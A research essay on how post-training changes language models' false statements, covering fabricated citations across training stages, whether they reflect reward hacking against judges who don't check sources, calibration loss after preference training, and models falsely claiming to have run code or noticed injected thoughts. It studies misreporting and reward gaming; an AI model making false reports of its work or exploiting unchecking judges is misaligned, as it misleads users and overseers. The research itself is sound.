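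The average numbers of citations give an *f* of about 37% for the Tülu 3 8B base model and 45% for the final model. In the 70B series, *f* falls from about 40% to 33%. These figures are rough, because answers differ in length and invented citations probably cluster in the same answers. Still, they suggest that, under the same training recipe, the 70B model became somewhat more accurate as it cited more, while the 8B model became less accurate.

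SFT accounted for 60% to 68% of the total rise in fabrication in each series. DPO added another 12 to 16 points, and the last stage changed the rate by less than 2 points. This is only weak evidence against the view that outcome rewards produce fabrication, because the tasks in Tülu 3's RLVR had little to do with references.

The base and final models could differ in reliability despite their similar shares, because the base models cited in so few answers that those answers may be unusual. When the prompt contained only the question, the odds of fabrication in base models were about seven times as high for works that do not exist as for well-known ones. Naboulsi mentions that base models often repeat the prompt. If a model repeated the title of a nonexistent paper and the software recorded it as a citation, the answer would count as fabricated although the model had invented nothing. The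 OLMo 2 base model's share also rests on about 190 answers, so sampling error could move it by around 7 points either way. A fairer comparison would match the checkpoints by question type and prompt before dividing one rate by the other.

### What happens when the prompt asks for sources

Naboulsi considers the prompt's effect his clearest result. According to his statistical model, asking for citations lowered fabrication in base models from 9.0% of answers to 0.8% and raised it in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. Each model's weights were the same under both prompts, so the request caused these changes.

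The base models mostly stopped citing, so the fall does not show that the request made them careful. A document that asks for "at least two academic citations" may be an exam paper or an assignment sheet, and a base model may continue it with another instruction. Post-trained models treat the same sentence as a request and comply.

A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, did the opposite of the other three. It was one of three checkpoints that Naboulsi later added from his registered list. Asking it for citations raised its observed fabrication rate from 47.8% to 71.7%. In the Llama 3.1 70B base model, from which Tülu 3 70B was made, the rate fell from 23.0% to 0.2%. Naboulsi does not know why Qwen differs. The reason may be chatbot text in its pretraining data, since Liu and colleagues found signs of such text in the Qwen2.5 base models they tested. With Qwen included, asking for citations barely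 lowered the average rate for base models (from 11.9% to 10.1%), while the rise in post-trained models stayed almost the same size. A model that its developer labels "base" may therefore still make many reports.

The long-answer prompt tests whether models fabricated more when asked for citations only because they wrote more. In post-trained models, the estimated fabrication rate was 73.8% when the prompt asked for citations and 45.5% when it asked for a long answer. The difference is 28.4 points, or 12.6 without the correction for wrongly confirmed citations. Both figures are well above the 5-point threshold that Naboulsi set in advance for attributing an effect to the citation request itself.

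The two factors give more detail about each prompt's effect. This table combines all twelve original checkpoints, nine of them post-trained. The fabrication rates are averages over the three fields, so the shares derived from them are approximate.

| Prompt | Answers with a citation (%) | Answers with a fabricated citation (%) | Fabricated share of citing answers (%) | Citations per citing answer |
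|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 67.7 | 33 | 49 | 1.3 |
| Asks for two citations | 66.6 | 52 | 78 | 2.2 |
| Permits uncertainty | 31.9 | 11 | 35 | 1.4 |
| Asks for a long answer | 70.2 | 37 | 53 | 1.4 |

Asking for citations barely changed the overall share of answers with citations, because base models cited less often and post-trained models cited more often. It mainly increased the number of citations in each answer, which gave the models more chances to invent one. Across all fifteen checkpoints, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the difference between how base and post-trained models responded to the request from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. Naboulsi warns against reading the remaining difference as a separate tendency to invent, because the request also changes the number of citations.

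Permission to be uncertain lowered both factors and had a larger effect where a citation was more likely to be false. Fabrication fell from 29.4% to 8.2% for little-cited works and from 55.0% to 13.9% for nonexistent ones, but only from 16.2% to 11.4% for well-known ones. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a low rate has less room to fall. But the models could evidently withhold many citations they would otherwise have invented.

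### Whether fabricated citations are reward hacking

Naboulsi wanted to test whether training rewards models for citations that look good to a judge who does not check them. He predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on questions about real but little-cited works. A model probably cannot recall these works, but a reader would expect them to exist, so the model should be especially likely to invent convincing citations.

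The prediction failed. In the original twelve checkpoints, the increase in the odds of fabrication at each stage was 1.09 times as large for little-cited works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). That design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi expected. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83% and the ratio was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), which is slightly in the opposite direction.

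This result is evidence against the idea that models learn to fabricate selectively where the incentive is strongest. It is weaker evidence against the judge view in general, because a judge who never looks up references is equally unlikely to catch an invented one on any kind of question, so a bonus for citing would raise fabrication on all of them.

In a separate experiment, Naboulsi built a preference model to test whether such a judge would favour the post-trained answers. It used four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked, but had no information on whether the works existed. He trained it on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 series, half of them from post-trained checkpoints, then had it compare 3,600 pairs of answers from the base and final versions of OLMo 2. It preferred the final model's answer in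 85.8% of pairs.

Nearly all of that preference was for more citations. Among the 904 pairs with the same number of citations, the figure was 51.6%, close to chance, and all but 48 of these pairs were ties. A judge who counts sources without checking them would therefore reward the model that fabricates more, but this experiment does not support the idea that invented citations win because their details look convincing. It also does not show that such a judge took part in training, because Naboulsi did not examine the preference data or reward models used to train Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

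His answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary obedience could produce the same results, since a model that follows a request for sources but cannot look any up will invent some. The large rise at SFT also fits behaviour cloning, if the people who wrote the example answers had access to the sources. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward is responsible.

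Naboulsi also tested whether a model's internal activity differs when it writes a fabricated citation. He trained a simple classifier on the activity of Tülu 3 8B and tested it on citations from other questions. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier ranked them correctly 88.6% of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the citations. The 88.6% result suggests that training could lower the second factor directly, by training the model to leave out the citations most likely to be false, although it does not show that the model itself identifies which works are invented.

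### OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3

The same problem arises when comparing finished models. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports results on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people. Accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3, while the hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI says this is because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both correct and incorrect, but adds that the cause needs more research.

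The system card does not make clear whether these percentages are shares of all questions or only of those the model attempted. They add up to less than 100% for both models, which suggests that they are shares of all questions and that the models left the rest unanswered. If so, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and got 25% of those wrong, while o3 attempted 92% and got 36% of those wrong.

On this reading, making more claims explains only part of the increase in hallucinations from o1 to o3. If o3 had made errors at o1's rate on the 92% of questions it attempted, it would have hallucinated on about 23% of all questions instead of 33%. The other 10 points come from its higher error rate.

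o3 could have that higher rate without being worse than o1 on the questions both models attempt, because the questions o1 left unanswered were probably harder. Suppose o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63% of questions that o1 attempted. The additional 29% that o3 attempted would then include 12% of all questions answered correctly and 17% answered incorrectly, an error rate of 59%. Its overall error rate would rise to 36%. A checkpoint that starts to report work on harder tasks could show the same pattern, so a comparison of P(false | report) should also look separately at the tasks on which both checkpoints make a report.

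PersonQA measures claims about people, not claims about work, but the same caution applies to Transluce's comparison of o3 with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### Getting a base model to report its work

The simplest way to get a base model to produce enough reports to study is to begin the prompt with example conversations in which an assistant describes its work. But the model also copies how often the assistant in the examples reports work. If all the examples contain "I ran this and it passed", the model will probably make such a claim in most of its answers, and its reporting rate will reflect the researchers' choice of examples more than its pretraining. Adding examples in which the assistant admits it could not run the code avoids this, but also gives the model honest behavior to copy. A study could vary the share of examples that contain claims of work and publish the results for each share.

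Later checkpoints should receive the same examples as the base model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Alignment Paradox*, a study of factual errors. They asked 22,267 questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. They prompted base models with examples, then tested the post-trained versions both with the same prompt and with their usual chat format.

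| Model | Base, example prompt | Post-trained, same prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Much of the increase in confident errors came from the prompt format, although Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of it. As the last two columns show, replacing the chat format with the base model's prompt removed 49% of the increase for Mistral, 85% for Llama and 66% for Qwen3. Training also had an effect, since the post-trained models still made more confident errors than the base models with the same prompt. Comparing base models under an example prompt with post-trained models in chat format would have made the whole increase look like an effect of training. These are errors of fact, so the sizes may not carry over to process reports, but a study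 of process reports would also need to test both models with the same prompt.

Researchers can also write the start of the report themselves, such as "I checked this by", and let the model finish the sentence. Every checkpoint then produces a report, which removes the difference in the first factor. This works badly if the model has no tools, because almost any natural ending to "I ran the code and" would be false. The second factor would then be close to 100% at every checkpoint, unless the model contradicts the opening and writes that it ran nothing. Post-training may teach a model to do this, whereas a base model is more likely to continue as the opening suggests, so the test would partly measure the ability to correct a false opening that the model did not write.

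A pre-written opening is more informative when the prompt contains a session log. The log could show a completed test run in half of the prompts and a run that never started in the other half. An opening such as "As for the tests, I" can be completed truthfully in both cases, so researchers can measure how well each checkpoint's report follows the log. The result doesn't show how often the model would mention the tests unprompted. It also depends on the wording, so the study should include several openings, some of which lead naturally towards an admission.

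Brief fine-tuning can teach a base model to answer in a usable form. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes experiments in which models chose between numbered options. SFT always came first because it taught the models to put an option number where the evaluation required one. The researchers generally used balanced examples in the early stages to avoid favouring either side, and most models entered the final stage with no strong preference. A study of process reports could similarly use equal numbers of "I ran the tests" and "I did not run the tests", each matched to a log that supports it. But the study would no longer measure the base model, because the fine-tuning would have set the rate of reporting and given the model practice in matching its reports to the log, which is part of what the study is meant to measure.

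## Does the loss of calibration explain false reports?

Huang and colleagues found that post-trained models assigned near-certain probability to far more wrong answers than base models did. This overconfidence might also cause false process reports. A model that is overconfident about facts may also be overconfident that it ran a program, and write "the tests pass" when it should have written that it could not tell. There is good evidence that post-training makes models overconfident about facts, but much less evidence that this extends to their own work.

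### Measuring calibration

A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options whatever the question. This model is perfectly calibrated but right only a quarter of the time.

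The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The table works this out for 100 invented answers.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence (%) | Share right (%) | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
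|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95 | 70 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 63 | | 18.0 |

This model has an ECE of 18 points and is overconfident in every bin. If it had given every answer a confidence of 63%, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone find the wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn of this weakness in ECE in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They add that a model's confidence can mean the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the percentage it states when asked, or the doubt it expresses through hedging and refusals. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. Someone reading a coding agent's report usually sees only the text, not the token probabilities.

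### Why base models are calibrated

OpenAI drew attention to the effect of post-training on calibration in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but not after post-training. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

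A base model's calibration follows from its training loss. Suppose that on some group of questions with two possible answers, a model assigns its top answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to about 0.673, so training pushes the probability towards 60%.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when its loss cannot be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of its most likely answer according to its confidence in that answer. They assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. They argue that the improvement is easy to learn if, before writing the first word, the model can predict which answers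 it is likely to give.

To test the theory, the researchers asked each model every question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the measure of the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

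Base models lost this calibration and became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer cannot predict it at the start. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect good calibration from an agent that takes many steps before it reports.

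### What post-training does to confidence

The theory covers SFT, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but not preference training or reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three checkpoints from one series based on Mistral 7B. The base and SFT checkpoints were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO checkpoint clearly was not.

Some of the difference between base and post-trained models could come from the chat format, as it did in Huang and colleagues' comparison of prompts. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of the format from that of training in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. For each model, they tested the base version, the post-trained version with the base model's prompt, and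 the post-trained version in chat format. They measured confidence in four ways: the probability of each answer letter, the probability of "true" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a phrase such as "somewhat high". The table gives the average ECE of the six models in percentage points.

| Measure of confidence | Base | Post-trained, base prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
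|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Probability of "true" | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Confidence in words | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

On the first measure, post-training added 13.1 points to the error and the chat format added another 2.7, so the format explains only a small part of the change. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 5.7 points to 10.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smallest Gemma. Post-training also raised the models' accuracy by an average of 3.7 points.

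The last two rows matter more for process reports, which are statements in text. Base models were already badly calibrated when they stated their confidence in words or numbers. In these tests the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so a model that agreed with everything would score very badly. Still, base models' well-calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee that their written statements about certainty are reliable.

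Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models trust an answer more when it is their own. They put the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 15.8 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 points when stated as a percentage and 26.8 points when expressed in words. The difference on the last measure ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama to 46.1 for the larger Qwen3. Presenting a model's answer as the user's improved the model's calibration without retraining.

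If this bias extends to reports of work, a model would be more likely to treat "I ran the tests" as true when the sentence came from its own earlier output than when it came from a user, and would be slower to withdraw it. The experiment used only exam questions, so this is a guess.

### Confident errors at each stage

Neither experiment separates the stages after SFT in a series that also includes outcome reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues separated them for Tülu 3 8B, using the same questions and 95% threshold for a confident answer as in their comparison of prompts. The last column is calculated from their results.

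| Checkpoint | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Share of confident answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8.0 |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 11.6 |
| RLVR | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13.5 |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers in which it was at least 95% confident. The base model meets this standard, and the later checkpoints fall progressively further short of it. The number of confident errors grew from 63 to 852, or about 13.5-fold. Part of this growth comes from the model giving confident answers more often, as with the fabricated citations in Naboulsi's study. Confident answers, whether right or wrong, became 4.2 times as common, and the share of them that were wrong grew 3.2-fold.

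These figures are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Huang and colleagues count 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same Llama 3.1 8B base model in different parts of their paper. Their measure also depends on answer length, because ordinary variation in wording lowers the average token probability of a full sentence. In a second series, based on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, when the model began to answer in sentences, then rose to 655 after DPO. Answers from the Tülu 3 checkpoints were all about three tokens long, so length does not explain the rise in that series.

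The evidence on SFT is mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it did little harm, but Huang and colleagues found that it quadrupled confident errors in Tülu 3. The two studies used different SFT data and defined confidence differently, one by agreement among sampled answers and the other by token probability. Both found that DPO made models overconfident.

### How a reward raises confidence

Overconfidence is a predictable result of training towards a reward. In its standard form, preference training looks for the model π that maximises

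average reward − *β* × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting checkpoint and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers. It grows as the new model moves away from the old one. For a given prompt *x*, the probabilities of all answers *y* must add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so the quantity

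*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

has to be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

The odds formula in the payoff example for judges is this solution applied to two answers.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, and the reward for the more likely answer is higher by 1. With *β* = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of 70 to 30 by e², or about 7.4, which raises the probability of the more likely answer to 94.5%. The model has learned nothing new about the question, so that answer is still right 70% of the time, and the model is overconfident by 24.5 percentage points.

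This also happens when the judge has no preference for confident answers and the reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over many questions of this kind, the more likely answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3, a gap of 0.4. The more likely answer's probability then rises to 83.9% with the same *β*, and to 99.2% with *β* = 0.1.

This change makes the model more accurate, which gives developers a reason to accept it. A model that samples its answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% is right 58% of the time on these questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it gives the more likely answer 94.5% of the time, it is right 67.8% of the time. The same shift toward the more likely answer also makes the model less calibrated.

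DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers further than the formula suggests. If the training data always mark the same answer as chosen, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and Huang and colleagues prove that the pressure to widen it never reaches zero. They also ran DPO on a Mistral model for ten passes through the data. Between the first pass and the eighth, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Developers usually make far fewer passes, and the first few did much less damage.

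Xiao and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a model trained on their choices may give that answer almost every time. They argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

### Restoring calibration

Developers can restore much of the lost calibration with further training. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on questions with known answers. In one version of the method, they grouped the questions by the model's confidence and added a loss term that pulled each group's confidence towards its accuracy. Calibration error fell from 14.2–20.1 points to 2.4–6.5 points, depending on the model and the original training method. The researchers argue that this doesn't reduce accuracy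 up to a certain level of performance, beyond which developers have to choose between better calibration and higher accuracy.

Huang and colleagues changed DPO itself by capping the gap between chosen and rejected answers, with a lower cap when the original model was uncertain. After eight passes, this version made 1,559 confident errors instead of 2,409 and kept its accuracy at 47.6%.

A change to the reward can have a similar effect in outcome reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* after each answer. They gave it 1 point for a right answer, as usual, and subtracted the Brier score, which is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

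*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the chance *p* that the answer is right, where the reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, a model could get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, would receive 0.

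The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | ECE on HotpotQA (points) | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | ECE elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
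| Reward for right answers, minus Brier score | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

Training with the ordinary reward cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 53 points to 37 because the model became more accurate, not because it learned to express doubt. The trained model was right 63% of the time, so it would have had the same 37-point error if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

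Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced the error to 34 points, so most of the improvement in the last row came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of a reward for right answers and a Brier score. On unfamiliar datasets, Damani and colleagues' model still had an error of 21 points and sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

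### Errors that calibration does not prevent

A calibrated model still makes false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that calibration in a base model is a reason to expect false statements.

They start by comparing two tasks, producing a valid answer and recognising one. A model that produces mostly valid answers gives them higher probabilities than invalid ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to sort valid answers from invalid ones. If nothing in the training data allows a model to sort them, it will also make mistakes when it answers. Their result, in its simplest form, is

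error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers / invalid answers) − *δ*

The misclassification rate is the share of answers the model gets wrong when it sorts an even mix of valid and invalid ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration. Birthdays, the standard example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the data is correct.

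A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors. But it would predict its training text badly, because people's writing contains many birthdays and few such admissions, and its *δ* would be large. A well-calibrated pretrained model will therefore make some of these errors.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages this, because most benchmarks reward guessing, as outcome rewards do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench, which grades changes to real software by running tests.

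"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that a test state a confidence target *t*, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and should say that it does not know.

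This argument better explains why a model might invent a birthday than why it might invent a test run. Kalai and colleagues judge an answer using only the prompt and the response, and they acknowledge that some errors depend on facts outside both. Whether a process report is true often depends on such facts. "I tested this on my machine" can be true in a forum post and false in a model's answer, so the training data need not contain any error. If the prompt includes the session log, the report fits their framework, but the model then has the information it needs to tell a valid report from an invalid one, so the argument from missing knowledge no longer applies.

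### From facts to events in a session

The probability that a model writes a sentence differs from its confidence that the sentence is true. The base model in the forum example is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of posts, yet all its claims to have tested code are false. A model can therefore make many false process reports without losing any calibration.

Overconfidence can also make false reports less common. Suppose an agent's log shows that the tests never started, and the agent is 70% likely to report this correctly and 30% likely to claim that they passed. If post-training sharpens the preference as in the example above, the probability of the false claim falls to 5.5%. Sharpening makes a false report more common only if it was already the more likely report, or if the reward favours the claim itself. The second case is the judge explanation, which does not depend on calibration.

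A clear log in the context also leaves little to be uncertain about. Sethi and Kenzhebayev's models almost stopped giving dishonest responses when they had to state first whether retrieval had succeeded. If the models had firmly believed that a failed retrieval had worked, they should have stated that it had. It seems more likely that they could read the failure in the context but did not use it when they answered freely.

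Overconfidence is a better explanation when the record leaves room for doubt, as with the linter output that did not show whether there were any faults. It can also lead an agent to overstate its success. To report that a fix works, an agent has to judge how its code will behave, which is much more like answering a factual question than remembering whether a command ran. An agent can also lose part of the record, for example when software deletes its earlier reasoning. It then has to guess what it did, and a model that is usually overconfident may report that guess as a memory.

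If overconfidence causes models to misreport their sources and their work, misreporting should rise at the same training stages as overconfidence. Three studies tested the same Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, and the table shows how much each measure changed at each stage.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers (Huang and colleagues) | +195 | +363 | +231 |
| Answers with a fabricated citation (Naboulsi) | +26.2 points | +15.5 points | +1.7 points |
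| Gap in faithful summaries (Zahraei and colleagues) | no base figure | +19.8 points | −2.9 points |

DPO made all three measures worse. But RLVR contributed 29% of the total rise in confident errors and only 4% of the rise in fabricated citations, and it slightly narrowed the gap in faithful summaries. SFT contributed a quarter of the rise in confident errors and 60% of the rise in fabricated citations. The measures do not move together closely enough to suggest one common cause. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different questions and prompts, and none of the measures includes false claims of having run something. Still, it shows that developers cannot assume a stage that increases overconfidence about facts will increase other kinds of false statement by a similar amount.

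Naboulsi's classifier for ordinary true and false statements supports the same conclusion, because it could not recognise fabricated citations. The internal distinction between true and false facts in Tülu 3 8B did not extend even to this closely related kind of false statement.

### A calibration curve for "I ran this code"

Researchers could measure calibration for process reports directly. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, the standard measures need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label for each example. For a report such as "I ran this code", the label comes from the execution record, which is usually more definite than a trivia answer key.

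A study could prepare sessions in which the code ran and finished, ran and crashed, or never started. At the end of each session, researchers would ask the model whether the code had run to completion, then record the probability it assigned to "yes" and the percentage confidence it stated. They would group the answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its sessions in which the record shows a completed run. Repeating this at every checkpoint would show whether calibration gets worse during training, and at which stage.

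The code should have finished in half of the sessions. If it had finished in 95% of them, a model that always answered "95%" would have a calibration error of zero without detecting any failures. For the same reason, the study should report the false positive rate (how often the model claims the code finished when it did not) and how well the model's confidence separates sessions where the code finished from those where it did not.

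The experiment should also vary how much of the log the model can see. If the full log is in the context, a capable model's confidence that the code ran should be close to 0% or 100%, and a false report would mean that the model failed to read or use the log. If part of the log is missing, intermediate confidence would be appropriate, and overconfidence could lead to a false report. To test whether the bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found extends to reports of work, the experiment could place the claim "the code ran" in the user's turn in some sessions and in the model's own turn in others.

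Damani and colleagues tested a similar situation by altering HotpotQA so that a third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. The model could therefore check its context to see whether it had the evidence, much as it could check a log to see whether a program ran. After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence did not predict whether its answers were right, but after training with the Brier score it did so moderately well. However, the model was rating its answers, not reporting which paragraphs it had received. A missing paragraph also didn't guarantee a wrong answer, because the model could sometimes answer from memory, whereas a report that a program passed its tests must be false if the program never started.

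The most useful comparison would be between the model's answer to the direct question and the report it writes unprompted. Suppose a checkpoint has not run the code but writes "I ran the code and it works". If it gives a 3% probability in the same session that the code ran, that estimate is accurate, so better calibration would not prevent the false report. If it gives 97%, the estimate is wrong, and training of the kind that Xiao and colleagues or Damani and colleagues used might help.

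## Does post-training add false reports or remove them?

In most comparisons so far, post-training made models less truthful. Invented citations, altered summaries, imagined tools and confident errors became more common at some stage after pretraining. Some experiments found the opposite. In the clearest of them, a base model reported noticing an event that had not happened about 40% of the time, and its post-trained version never made that false report.

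### Asking a model what it noticed

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added concept vectors to the internal activity of Claude models and asked them whether they noticed anything. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity at one layer just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for the same request with other words. Adding this vector during another conversation pushes the model towards the idea of bread, although the word is not in the prompt.

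The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" in this way, then asks the model whether it detects one and what it is about. Some trials contain no injection. The detection rate is how often the model claims to detect an injected thought in trials with an injection, and the false positive rate is how often it does so in trials without one.

These claims are similar to process reports but not the same, because noticing a strange thought is not work. The experimenter's list of injections, rather than a session log, can show that they are false. But unlike most studies of false reports, the test includes many trials in which the event certainly did not happen.

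At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Base models had fairly high false positive rates, and none of them correctly identified injections more often than it reported ones that weren't there. Even the successful answers may include made-up details. For example, Opus 4.1 described one thought as standing out unnaturally, which Lindsey could not verify.

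*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the test on models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma 3 27B. The base version claimed to detect an injection in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials that had one, depending on the injection's strength, and in 42.3% of trials that had none, so its answers carried no information about the injection. The post-trained version claimed detection about as often when there was an injection (38.2% of trials), but never when there was none.

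The zero rate of false claims holds only for certain prompts. The post-trained model made more false claims when the prompt did not mention injections or described them as being "on the tip of your tongue", and when the researchers rewrote the conversation as a story or gave the speakers names. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and writing "Trial 30" instead reliably led the model to claim that it detected a thought about apples.

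### What DPO changed and SFT did not

The same study tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, an update of OLMo 3. The false positive rate was high in the base model and stayed high after SFT. After DPO, it fell to about zero, and the model detected injections better than chance for the first time.

To find which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's own data, changing one part of the method at a time. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points. A model that answers at random or always answers no scores zero.

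| Training | Starting checkpoint | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | SFT | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy of the starting model | SFT | +12.8 |
| DPO | Base | +8.4 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected answers assigned at random | SFT | +0.6 |
| No further training | SFT | −11.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | SFT | −13.5 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | SFT | −16.2 |
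| DPO with every preference reversed | SFT | −21.8 |

Training on the chosen answers alone barely changed the model's score, while training it with DPO to prefer those answers over the rejected ones raised the score by 26 points. A different loss that also compared the two answers raised it by 14.3 points, so the improvement did not require DPO's particular formula. Reversing the preferences made the model worse than before training, so the improvement also depended on which answers were preferred.

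The negative scores mean that a model claimed detection more often without an injection than with one. The scoring method may partly explain this. The researchers told the language model judging the answers to count incoherent ones as no detection, and a strong injection can make answers incoherent.

These results fit the argument that copying good answers does not teach a model when to withhold a claim. They seem to be only weak evidence against the view that preference training rewards claims a judge cannot check. No judge can see whether a model noticed a thought, but the view also requires the judge to give some credit for the claim. Answers in ordinary preference data seldom mention injected thoughts, so there was little for a judge to reward. The experiment shows that preference training can reduce one kind of false claim, but not what it does to claims that impress people.

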